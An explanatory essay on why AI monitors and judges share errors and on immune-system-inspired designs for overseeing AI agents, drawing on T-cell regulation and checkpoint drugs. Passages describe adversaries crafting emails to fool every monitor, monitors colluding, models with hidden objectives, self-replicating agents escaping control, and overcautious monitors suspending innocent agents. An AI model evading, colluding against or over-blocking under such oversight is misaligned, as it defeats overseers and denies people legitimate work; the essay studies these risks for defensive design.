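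Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on what a panel of such judges is worth. Nine models from seven makers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

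*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)*

Here *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges gave 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges at this correlation could not raise that above 2.6. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item, and unanimous verdicts would be wrong 0.02% of the time. In fact, all nine were wrong on 51 items, and unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

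Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 effective votes, so ambiguous sentences don't explain the result. People did disagree about many of the items, and some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings. The panel was also equivalent to about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Groups of ten people, simulated from the human answers, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, though the simulation treats people as interchangeable. Kohli's judges all date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

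Using judges from different makers helped surprisingly little. Pairs from the same maker had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different makers, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from two different makers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven makers lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a modest drop in correlation achieves so little. If two monitors accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept the same false claim with probability

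*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on true and false statements. They took the models' judgements from their written answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to label statements true or false. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families.

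If two monitors each miss 10% of forged invoices and their errors are independent, both will miss the same forgery 1% of the time. At the correlations above, that rises to 4.2% for 0.36 and 3.3% for 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each monitor misses only 7%, the joint miss rate is 2.8%, so two better monitors from the same family can jointly miss fewer forgeries than two weaker ones from different families. In the experiment, using different families cut joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

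The formula also shows that a correlated monitor can still be useful. At a correlation of 0.36, the second monitor catches only 58% of the forgeries that the first one misses, compared with 90% if the two were independent. Most companies would still want a tool that caught more than half of the fraud they were missing.

Results are similar in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors came on questions that some model had answered correctly. Having a person review any question on which even one model disagreed would catch many more of the errors, but it would also cause the false alarms described above.

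### A dispute about open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to tasks with no single right answer, such as proposing a plan. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group were about weaving.

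In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues used. The critics also found many small groups of metaphors where the original paper's chart showed two.

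The criticism reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Pairs from the original data passed the threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the critics' own 750 metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, partly because nobody has collected comparable answers from people. The multiple-choice evidence matters more for safety, since agents can all use the same metaphor without causing harm.

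It is also hard to tell whether models are still becoming more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found more agreement between pairs of 2026 models than between pairs of 2024 models, but the newer set also contained more closed frontier models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of age from that of type. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of models used to take measurements from text, found that newer models agreed more partly because they followed the counting rule more correctly. Some convergence therefore comes from improved accuracy, which is desirable. Even so, on one measure, two frontier models' results had a correlation of only 0.61.

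### Why models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an error common on the web can end up in all of them. More and more of that text comes from other models. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can pass on mistakes more directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and model-written text as possible causes of the similarity they found, but they could not test this because companies keep their training details secret.

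Many products are also built on a few base models. Kim and colleagues found that one of Meta's image-handling models and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. For a Google model and a model from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although neither company had publicly described a connection. A customer who bought those two as independent checks would effectively have had only one.

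Later training makes models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their early results suggest that changing the network's architecture may not be enough to reverse it. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, cites experiments on two open model families in which the convergence was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. The experimenters argued that this stage amplifies an existing similarity.

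Safety training has the same weakness. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a model learning early to fake good behaviour. The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice were learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and they shared almost all their failure conditions. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, but it suggests that monitors from rival companies could have the same blind spots because their makers used the same methods.

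The market offers more suppliers than it used to. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026). This measure gives more weight to developers with a larger share of use. But it doesn't account for errors that suppliers share, which can be substantial, since Kohli's seven suppliers yielded the equivalent of about two independent votes.

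### What would make the checks more independent

Monitors are probably most reliably independent when they check different evidence. Someone who can fake an email can't necessarily alter the company's purchase orders, so a monitor that checks those orders could catch the fraud even if it ran on the same model as the invoice agent. If two monitors from different makers both read only the email, the same fake could fool both, so they would offer less protection than their different makers suggest.

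Using different mechanisms can also help. A few lines of code that reject unlisted bank accounts will reject them however persuasive an email is, and a person may notice what every model overlooks. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, with methods that read and adjust a model's internal representations, because in theory the two fail under mostly different conditions. Gorbett and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the methods that use internal representations. Their probes cut joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

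Changing the prompt can make what models write more varied, but it may not make their mistakes less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by changing only the prompt. Rewording Kohli's prompt, however, left the judges' effective votes almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced them slightly, to 1.9.

Before relying on a set of monitors, companies can measure shared errors directly by planting known frauds and counting how many get past all the monitors. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for cases where nobody knows the right answers. It gives two models a statement and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses the more dangerous cases, in which both models confidently accept the false statement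 and reject the true one. A detector trained to find shared errors ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar material, but only about 65% on new datasets; guessing would give 50%.

However, a monitor chosen because it differs from the others may also be less accurate, and the joint error rate can then rise even as the correlation falls. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would increase the nine judges' effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5 and close roughly half of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Nobody has yet shown how to halve the correlation with language models. Diversity also seems to matter in the body, where regulatory T cells appear to protect less well when their receptors are too alike.

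All these measurements come from ordinary questions that nobody designed to defeat the whole panel. A forger has a reason to look for emails that fool every monitor, and can try thousands of versions against publicly available models before sending one. The monitors could also collude, which would make their failures correlated by design. In either case, the joint failure rate could be far higher than the averages suggest.

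## How the immune system restrains itself

Advocates of regulatory AI often use the immune system as their model. Its many kinds of cells act without a central controller. They destroy infections and tumours, but some can also attack healthy tissue. Several layers of restraint usually prevent this, and researchers have learned what each layer does mainly by removing it.

### How T cells recognise their targets

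T cells are white blood cells that check other cells for signs of infection. Nearly every cell in the body cuts some of its proteins into short fragments, called peptides, and displays them on its surface in holders called MHC molecules. A cell infected with a virus also displays pieces of viral protein. Each T cell carries many copies of a single receptor, which binds to some peptides but not to others. Anything the receptor binds is called an antigen. Killer T cells, which carry a surface molecule called CD8, destroy cells that display a matching peptide. Helper T cells, which carry one called CD4, release chemical signals that support the rest of the immune response.

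The genome is too small to hold a separate gene for every receptor, so each developing T cell builds its own receptor genes from randomly chosen segments. One half of the receptor uses two types of segment, and the other half uses three. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's medicine prize, lists 54 and 61 segments of the first two types, and 67, 2 and 14 of the other three. Choosing one of each type gives about six million combinations. The cell also adds and trims DNA at random where the segments meet, which raises the number of possible receptors above 10¹⁵.

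This randomness lets T cells recognise viruses that have never infected anyone, but it also means some receptors will inevitably fit the body's own peptides. The immunologist Paul Ehrlich called this danger "horror autotoxicus".

*Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023) discusses two studies that looked for a feature distinguishing the body's own peptides from foreign ones and found only tiny statistical differences. A single mutation can turn a peptide that T cells ignore into one that provokes a response. Even if a simple rule existed, it would probably not stay useful for long, because germs whose peptides happened to pass as human would survive and spread. The body therefore has to test T cells against its own peptides one at a time.

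### Deletion in the thymus

This testing happens in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone where T cells mature. Cells in the thymus display the body's own peptides, and a young T cell dies if it binds to one of them too strongly. The AIRE gene widens the test by making thymus cells produce proteins otherwise found only in particular tissues. People without a working AIRE gene develop autoimmune disease in several glands.

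The test appears far from complete. A T cell spends four or five days in the thymus, long enough to meet about 500 of the cells that display peptides. Mora and Walczak cite an estimate that these encounters cover about 7,000 peptides, or 2% to 10% of those the body displays. The estimate is indirect, but other researchers have found many self-reactive T cells in healthy people's blood.

Partial deletion can still help if one T cell cannot start an attack alone. In one theory, a response begins only when about 40 T cells recognise the same peptide. After deletion, 10 to 30 cells might recognise one of the body's own peptides, compared with 50 to 100 for a foreign one. But the number of matching T cells before deletion varies at least tenfold between peptides. If 200 T cells recognise one of the body's own peptides and the thymus removes half, the remaining 100 are more than enough to start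 an attack, so something outside the thymus has to restrain them.

### The discovery of regulatory T cells

In the 1970s, many immunologists thought that "suppressor" T cells restrained the immune system. They had no reliable way to identify these cells, and their methods were inconsistent. Then gene sequencing showed that a stretch of mouse DNA thought to be essential to suppressor cells did not exist. Most researchers abandoned the idea, but Shimon Sakaguchi in Japan did not. "I knew suppressor T cells were real", he told The Lancet (2025). His confidence came from experiments on mice whose thymus had been removed three days after birth. The mice developed autoimmune disease, but an injection of immune cells from normal mice could prevent it.

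The next step was to find which of the injected cells were responsible. About 10% of CD4 T cells in normal mice carry a molecule called CD25. In *Immunologic Self-Tolerance Maintained by Activated T Cells Expressing IL-2 Receptor α-Chains (CD25)* (1995), Sakaguchi, Sakaguchi and colleagues took immune cells from normal mice, destroyed those with CD25 and injected the rest into mice born without a thymus, which have very few T cells of their own. Three months later, all 22 mice that had received a standard dose had an inflamed stomach, 21 had inflamed ovaries and 16 had an inflamed thyroid. Another 18 mice received the same dose with the CD25 cells left in, and none developed an autoimmune disease.

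When the researchers restored the missing cells by injecting a preparation rich in CD25 cells along with the others, only one mouse in six developed stomach inflammation, and none developed any other autoimmune disease. All eight mice in the comparison group, which received no CD25 cells, had stomach inflammation. Timing also mattered. Normal immune cells protected all eight mice that received them at the start, but when the researchers waited ten days and gave a larger dose, six of eight mice still developed stomach inflammation.

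The cells that caused the disease came from healthy mice, so normal animals carry T cells that can attack their own organs. The animals stay well because other T cells suppress the harmful ones. This suppression also slows useful responses. Mice without CD25 cells rejected skin grafts from another strain after 12.7 days on average, compared with 16 days for mice given the full mixture.

Sakaguchi later named the suppressing cells regulatory T cells, or Tregs. Some immunologists remained sceptical, partly because ordinary T cells also carry CD25 once activated. A better marker came from research on a strain of mice called scurfy. The strain appeared by chance in the 1940s at a laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where researchers were studying radiation for the Manhattan Project. Male scurfy mice have scaly skin and swollen lymph nodes, and they die young.

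Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell, who worked at a biotechnology company in Washington State, traced the disease to a region of the X chromosome with about 20 genes. They checked the genes one after another, and the last one, which they named Foxp3, contained two extra DNA letters that cut its protein short. When they bred scurfy mice that also had a normal copy of the gene, the males stayed healthy. In 2001, they and their collaborators showed that mutations in the human version, FOXP3, cause IPEX, a rare autoimmune disease that kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant.

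Sakaguchi's team connected the two discoveries in 2003 by finding that CD25 cells use Foxp3 and that adding the gene to ordinary CD4 T cells turned them into Tregs. Ramsdell's group found that scurfy mice have no Tregs, so losing this one cell type is enough to cause fatal autoimmunity, even when the thymus still deletes self-reactive cells. *Thirty years in, regulatory T cells are ready for medicine* (Kawakami and Jain, 2026) adds that removing a mouse's Tregs at any age has the same result, so the body needs their suppression all the time. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

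### How CTLA-4 and PD-1 work

A T cell normally needs two signals before it responds. The first comes when its receptor binds to an antigen, and the second comes when CD28, another molecule on the T cell, binds to CD80 or CD86 on the cell that displays the antigen. A T cell that gets only the first signal tends to become unresponsive, which protects tissues that display their own peptides without any sign of infection.

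Immune checkpoints are receptors on immune cells that dampen the immune response when triggered. The checkpoint CTLA-4 binds to CD80 and CD86 more tightly than CD28 does, so it deprives T cells of the second signal. Ordinary T cells put CTLA-4 on their surface after activation, but Tregs carry it constantly. Tregs also use it to pull CD80 and CD86 off other cells and absorb them, which leaves those cells less able to activate T cells that arrive later. Kawakami and Jain describe mice that Sakaguchi's laboratory bred to lack CTLA-4 only in their Tregs. The mice developed fatal autoimmune disease within weeks. People with only one working copy of the CTLA-4 gene are prone to a wide range of autoimmune disorders, according to *The immunobiology and therapeutic potential of regulatory T cells in autoimmune diseases*.

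PD-1 mostly acts later, on activated T cells in the tissues. PD-L1, the protein that binds to it, appears on many kinds of cells, especially in inflamed tissue. This binding weakens the signals that keep a T cell active, so the T cell multiplies less and kills fewer cells. PD-1 and CTLA-4 are linked because some PD-L1 is attached to CD80 and cannot bind to PD-1 until a Treg uses its CTLA-4 to remove the CD80. A fault in the CTLA-4 of Tregs may therefore weaken both checkpoints.

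Tregs also suppress other T cells by consuming interleukin-2 (IL-2), a growth factor that activated T cells release. CD25 is part of the IL-2 receptor, and Tregs have so much of it that they can take up IL-2 before other cells do. Tregs cannot make IL-2 themselves, so the T cells they restrain also limit the number of Tregs. When those T cells become more active, they release more IL-2 and the Tregs multiply, and when the activity dies down, the Tregs lose their supply.

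Tregs can also stop suppressing other cells and begin to promote inflammation if they lose Foxp3. In Tregs from the thymus, the DNA around the Foxp3 gene lacks certain chemical tags that would help shut the gene down, so the cells usually remain Tregs for life. Tregs made in the laboratory keep many of these tags and often lose their ability to suppress other cells.

### Why Tregs may need to be diverse

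Tregs have random receptors too, and each one suppresses T cells mainly near the antigens that it recognises. Marsland, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Tregs self-organize into a computing ecosystem and implement a sophisticated optimization algorithm*, built a mathematical model to find out how many different receptors the Tregs need between them. A group of T cells with the same receptor is called a lineage. In the model, the number of ordinary T cells in lineage *i* changes at the rate

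*dλᵢ/dt = λᵢ Σₓ pᵢₓ vₓ (ρ − Qₓ)*

Here *λᵢ* is the number of cells in the lineage, *t* is time, and *Σₓ* means adding up the terms for every antigen *x*. The strength with which the lineage binds to antigen *x* is *pᵢₓ*, and the amount of that antigen in the body is *vₓ*. An activated T cell multiplies at the rate *ρ* if nothing suppresses it, and *Qₓ* is the suppression that Tregs provide near antigen *x*:

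*Qₓ = b Σⱼ rⱼₓ wⱼ*

Here, *wⱼ* is the number of cells in Treg lineage *j*, *rⱼₓ* is how strongly they bind to antigen *x*, and *b* is a constant that sets how much suppression they produce. If no Treg binds to a foreign antigen, *Qₓ* = 0, so T cells that bind to that antigen multiply at full speed.

Suppose a T cell binds equally well to two of the body's own antigens, each present at 100 units, and let *ρ* be 1. If the suppression *Qₓ* is 0.8 near the first antigen and 1.2 near the second, the two terms are +20 and −20, and the T cells do not multiply. But protein levels in the body change with growth and time of day. If the first antigen doubles to 200 units, its term rises to +40 and the T cells begin to multiply, even without an infection. If the suppression were exactly 1 near both antigens, the total would stay at zero regardless of the amount of either. Reliable tolerance therefore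 requires *Qₓ* to equal *ρ* at each of the body's own antigens.

In the model, Tregs approach this even coverage by competing for IL-2 and similar growth signals. Activated T cells release these signals near the antigen that they have recognised, and Tregs that bind to the same antigen have to share them. A Treg lineage whose antigens already attract many other Tregs gets little and shrinks, while one that recognises a neglected antigen has more to itself and grows. Marsland and colleagues measure the overlap between Treg lineages *j* and *k* as

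*φⱼₖ = Σₓ vₓ rⱼₓ rₖₓ*

The overlap φⱼₖ between two lineages is large when both bind strongly to the same abundant antigens. The populations provably settle where the total overlap, ½ *Σⱼₖ wⱼ φⱼₖ wₖ*, is as small as possible while the Tregs still keep every T cell lineage from growing in response to the body's own antigens. The same mathematics describes species that compete for food and end up eating different things.

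Competition can produce even coverage only if there are enough Treg lineages. Each of the body's own antigens adds one equation, *Qₓ = ρ*, and each Treg lineage adds one variable, *wⱼ*. With equal numbers of lineages and antigens, the equations usually have a solution, but it makes some populations negative, which is impossible. If receptors bind to antigens at random and the numbers are large, a solution without negative populations almost always exists when there are more than two Treg lineages per antigen, and almost never exists when there are fewer. Ordinary T cell lineages must meet the same condition. Tolerance therefore fails suddenly as diversity falls. In simulations with 100 antigens, suppression became even at about 200 Treg lineages.

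Far fewer Treg lineages could still provide some suppression at every antigen, and the animal might seem healthy until the amounts of its proteins shifted. Adding more cells from the same lineages would not solve this problem, because they would add suppression only where those lineages already bind.

Marsland and colleagues estimate that people have at most about a million distinct antigens of their own and about 3.5 million Treg lineages, which would put them above the threshold. Mora and Walczak's figures imply only 60,000 to 300,000 self-peptides, so the margin could be wider. It could also be narrower, because real receptors don't bind at random, and similar receptors contribute less than different ones.

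Experiments suggest that Treg diversity matters, but they have not established a sharp threshold. Mice of a strain prone to diabetes have unusually uniform Treg receptors. In another experiment, researchers gave mice that lacked working Tregs either Tregs from normal mice or Tregs from mice engineered to have less varied receptors. The normal Tregs reliably prevented autoimmune disease, but the less varied ones kept only 5 of 16 mice healthy. In a third experiment, researchers injected Tregs from normal mice into mice with about half the usual Treg diversity. The injected Tregs multiplied and eventually made up more than 20% of the animals' Tregs, while Tregs from the less diverse mice did not multiply in normal mice. This fits the model, in which a low-diversity population leaves some antigens uncovered and new Tregs that recognize those antigens can multiply.

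Marsland and colleagues acknowledge that all these results have many possible explanations. As a more direct test, they propose reducing the Tregs from a normal mouse to a few lineages, multiplying those until the total number of cells is back to normal, and injecting them into mice without T cells of their own. Repeating this with different numbers of lineages could show whether autoimmunity appears gradually or all at once. Mora and Walczak note that Tregs make up only about 5% to 10% of CD4 T cells, and that nobody has worked out whether this is enough to provide the suppression such theories require.

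### Tumours and checkpoint drugs

Too much restraint is also dangerous. T cells can recognise many tumours by their mutated proteins, but some tumours attract Tregs, which suppress the T cells that would attack them. In 2004, Curiel and colleagues found that ovarian tumours release a chemical signal, CCL22, that attracts Tregs, and that patients with more Tregs in their tumours died sooner. Many tumour cells also display PD-L1, which triggers the PD-1 checkpoint on T cells that reach them.

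Cancer doctors can block these brakes with antibodies. Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4 and nivolumab blocks PD-1. The CheckMate 067 trial compared the two drugs, alone and together, in 945 people with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Larkin and colleagues published the first results in 2015. They classed side effects as severe if they were grade 3 or 4 on the standard scale, where grade 4 is life-threatening.

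| Treatment | Patients with severe side effects from treatment | Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab (blocks CTLA-4) | 27% | 2.9 months |
| Nivolumab (blocks PD-1) | 16% | 6.9 months |
| Both | 55% | 11.5 months |

The side effects are largely autoimmune and include inflammation of the bowel, liver and skin. If the two drugs caused severe side effects independently, about 39% of patients on both would have had them, but 55% did. This suggests that each checkpoint had been preventing some of the damage that blocking the other would cause. For many patients with a deadly cancer, the benefit was still worth the risk.

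A more selective treatment would remove only the Tregs inside the tumour. These cells often carry a molecule called CCR8. Clinical trials are testing antibodies that use CCR8 to find and destroy them, according to Nobel Prize Outreach. The rest of the body would then keep most of its Tregs.

### The TGN1412 trial

Attempts to strengthen restraint can also go wrong. The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that binds to CD28 and activates T cells with hardly any signal from their antigen receptors. In rodents, antibodies of this kind mainly increased the number and activity of Tregs, so the company hoped TGN1412 would treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

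On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the drug at about the same time. All six had a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemical signals that drive inflammation. They were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. Multiple organs began to fail in at least four of them. All six survived, but *Living in LALA land?* reports that some suffered permanent injury.

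The drug had activated the volunteers' effector memory T cells, which respond quickly because they have already been exposed to an antigen. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, tests on monkeys had given little warning because these cells do not carry CD28 in the species that the company used. The monkeys had released a small amount of cytokines, and *TGN1412* argues that this should have made the company more cautious. The review also criticises the lack of tests on human cells and the choice of starting dose, which the company had calculated from a dose that seemed harmless in animals.

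A later experiment showed how Tregs had hidden the drug's danger in rodents. In *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice*, Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues (2009) gave mice a similar antibody. It activated ordinary T cells as well as Tregs, so the drug had not acted on Tregs alone even in the animals where it looked safe. The Tregs needed IL-2 from the ordinary T cells to respond, and they responded fast enough to keep cytokines at harmless levels. When the researchers removed the Tregs before giving the antibody, inflammatory cytokines spread through the body.

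Doctors face a similar difficulty when they try to boost Tregs with low doses of IL-2. The treatment has helped some patients whose transplanted immune cells were attacking their bodies, but Kawakami and Jain report that it is still hard to find a dose that increases Tregs without also activating the T cells they are supposed to suppress.

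## Where the comparison between AI and immunity holds and where it fails

Designers of regulatory AI face much the same difficulty as doctors who try to boost regulatory T cells (Tregs). Both want a defence strong enough to stop attacks but restrained enough to leave everything else alone. Since 2025, several groups have based designs on the immune system, mostly on the parts that detect and attack threats and much less on the parts that restrain the attack. They have built little of what they describe.

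### Four designs

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, compare immune systems with cybersecurity and AI alignment. They liken thymic deletion and Treg suppression to turning down any misalignment detector that raises too many false alarms, which lead people to stop paying attention. They liken the body's variety of cells and receptors to a variety of detection methods, some of which examine a model's answers and others its internal activity.

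They also want developers to check a model with methods other than those used to align it. They imagine a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light, removes the insects he can see and misses those that fled under the sofa. An inspector who relies on the same light will see no insects. Likewise, a developer who trains a model until a detector stops flagging problems learns little by running that detector again.

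Reis and La Cava offer broad principles and have not built a system. They cite an experiment in which four teams audited a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. One team found it by both studying the model's internal features and attacking its behaviour. This result supports combining different methods, but the experiment had no counterpart to a Treg. Reis and La Cava acknowledge that running several detectors takes more resources and tends to produce more false alarms, so their plan to use diverse detectors increases the need for restraint.

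*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes software that labels each message reaching an agent with its origin, such as a user, a tool or a retrieved document. Banu compares these labels to the MHC molecules that display a cell's contents. The software assigns the label according to the channel through which the message arrived, so the message's wording cannot change it. A forged email may claim to come from the finance director, but if the software labels emails as retrieved documents, the email cannot authorise a payment that requires a more trusted source. Banu proves this under the assumption that the attacker controls the text but not the channel. The proof doesn't rule out that the email will confuse the agent in other ways.

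Banu's counterpart of Treg suppression lowers an agent's confidence in a retrieved document that conflicts with a tool's output. This is sensible, but it does nearly the opposite of what a Treg does, because it makes the agent more suspicious of outside material, while a Treg restrains the cells that attack. Banu also uses "autoimmunity" for cases in which one agent invents a fact and others build on it. Those agents have failed to reject an error, whereas in autoimmunity a defence attacks something harmless.

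The software comes with 1,813 tests and 116 examples. Software tests show that code behaves as its programmer intended, but they don't show that it stops determined attackers. One of the software's monitors, which looks for agents stuck in unproductive loops, had mixed results in controlled benchmarks. A simple check for repetition was better at catching exact loops.

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose vaccines for agents. A vaccine might be a rule, or it might be a small adjustment to a model's parameters or internal activity that steers it away from a known attack. Before release, a "Thymus Simulator" would try each vaccine on a collection of harmless actions and measure

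*autoimmunity rate = harmless actions blocked / harmless actions tested*

The designers would typically reject a vaccine if its rate of wrongly blocked decisions reached a set limit, somewhere between 1% and 5%. The imagined company's agents make a million decisions a day, so even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 wrongly blocked decisions daily.

Shen and colleagues also adapt a standard model of epidemics. The number of infected agents, *I*, changes at the rate

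*dI/dt = βSI − σI*

where *S* is the number of susceptible agents, *β* is the infection rate and *σ* is the rate at which monitors or people disinfect agents. The infection grows when *βS* is greater than *σ*. Suppose an infected agent in the company passes a malicious instruction to one other agent per minute while all thousand are susceptible, and disinfecting it takes four minutes on average. Then *β* is 0.001 and *σ* is 0.25, so the infection keeps growing until fewer than 250 agents remain susceptible. The company could prevent the outbreak by protecting more than 750 agents in advance or by disinfecting each one in under a minute.

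The rest of the model miscounts agents. When a vaccine wears off, the equations remove the agent instead of making it susceptible again, and new vaccines add agents without taking them from another group. Shen and colleagues describe their work as a blueprint and have not run large-scale experiments on it.

*AI Immune System (AIS)* proposes the most ambitious design, in which agents would monitor one another across society. Sensors near the agents would report anomalies to "local guardians", which could isolate a program or limit its resources. Regional hubs would vote on harder cases within one to three seconds, and a global layer would share threat patterns and update policies. Responses would escalate from dialogue to restriction, then to isolation and finally to human judgement. People would make the decisions until 2027, and the network would become almost fully autonomous between 2032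 and 2035.

The project's first test was much smaller. In April and May 2026, bitgrit, which hosts machine-learning competitions, offered $3,000 in prizes for models that could sort conversations between AI agents into harmful and harmless. The competition tested classifiers on stored text, so it didn't test whether agents can monitor one another live or what happens when they isolate the wrong agent.

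### Counterparts for the parts of the immune system

| Part of the immune system | AI counterpart | What it would have to do | Whether anyone has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory T cell | An AI that restrains monitors | Recognise that an alarm concerns harmless behaviour and hold back the monitors there, while leaving the others active | None of the four groups has built one. Reis and La Cava propose turning down oversensitive detectors |
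| Immune checkpoint | A brake inside each monitor | Weaken the monitor's response when an approved agent presents a credential that attackers cannot forge or steal | None of the four designs includes one |
| Thymic selection | Tests on harmless behaviour before release | Reject monitors that would stop legitimate work, including rare kinds of work | Partly. Developers commonly measure false alarms, but Shen and colleagues' simulator is only a design |
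| Immune memory | A shared store of attacks and defences | Speed up the response to a returning attack without spreading a faulty defence | Partly. Security experts share databases of known attacks, but automatic vaccines for agents remain a proposal |
| MHC molecules | Labels for the origin of each message | Stay accurate however persuasive the message is | Yes, in Banu's software |

The lack of a counterpart to the regulatory T cell (Treg) matters most when a monitor suspends many innocent agents at once. For example, a company might switch to a new payment portal, and its monitor might mistake the unfamiliar address for an attack and suspend four hundred agents. A counterpart to the Treg would detect that all the alarms had the same harmless cause and release the agents that used the portal. The monitor could still stop anyone who used the confusion to send money elsewhere.

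Attackers would have good reason to exploit such a system, as some tumours exploit Tregs and checkpoints. A thief might steal a trusted credential or persuade the restraining AI that a fraud was routine. The company would therefore have to protect its credentials and restraining AI at least as well as its monitors. Credentials that expire quickly would limit the damage from a theft, but they would cause false alarms whenever a legitimate agent failed to renew one in time.

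### Different genomes and different fates

Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genome, and almost none can leave descendants after the person dies except through that person's children. A T cell that dies while fighting an infection therefore helps copies of its own genes survive. AIs in an ecosystem, however, may have different makers and competing owners, and one may gain when another fails.

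Banu compares the base model to the genome and the prompts that assign agents their roles to whatever makes cell types differ. On this view, a company running a thousand copies of one model is more like a body than a varied ecosystem is. But T cells with nearly identical genomes recognise different targets because their receptors are generated randomly, and different prompts may not give copies of a model as much variety. Rewording the prompt added little variety to Kohli's panel of AI judges.

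Diversity also makes some defences harder to share. One of Shen and colleagues' vaccines is a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Designers can reuse it in agents that run on the same base model, but they would have to make a new one for a model with a different internal structure. An ecosystem that mixes many models could still share rules and descriptions of attacks easily.

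A shared genome doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (2026) draws on a view of cancer as a breakdown in how cells form larger collectives. A tumour's cells descend from the body's own cells, with comparatively few mutations, yet they multiply in ways that harm the body. If such closely related cells can fail to cooperate, unrelated AIs need some reason other than kinship to do so.

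*Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* gives two reasons AIs might cooperate. They would have a common interest in self-preservation and a stable society whatever their other goals, and they can share knowledge with almost no effort and without losing it. These conditions might make cooperation more attractive than it is for animals that compete for food. However, AIs would still compete for computing power, money and customers. An AI could also benefit from a stable society while leaving the monitoring to others.

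### Privileges and the cost of policing

The body feeds its immune cells, carries them through the blood and lets them enter most tissues, while a microbe has to break in and find its own food. Defensive AIs have no such advantage over harmful ones unless somebody gives it to them.

This matters most for agents that spread outside any one company's control. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on outside language models. Such an agent could spread by copying its files, without stealing a model's parameters. Defensive agents sent after it would also need servers and access to models, and a hosting company might mistake them for intruders. They would also use resources for policing that their rivals could use to copy themselves. If the defenders reproduced as well, a variant that had stopped policing might spread faster than the rest.

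People could supply the missing privileges by funding the defenders, giving them signed credentials and cutting hostile agents off from servers and payments. The imagined company has already done most of this, because its monitors can read every agent's records and suspend any agent. The objection is therefore much weaker against regulatory AIs inside one organisation than against a loose ecosystem on the open internet.

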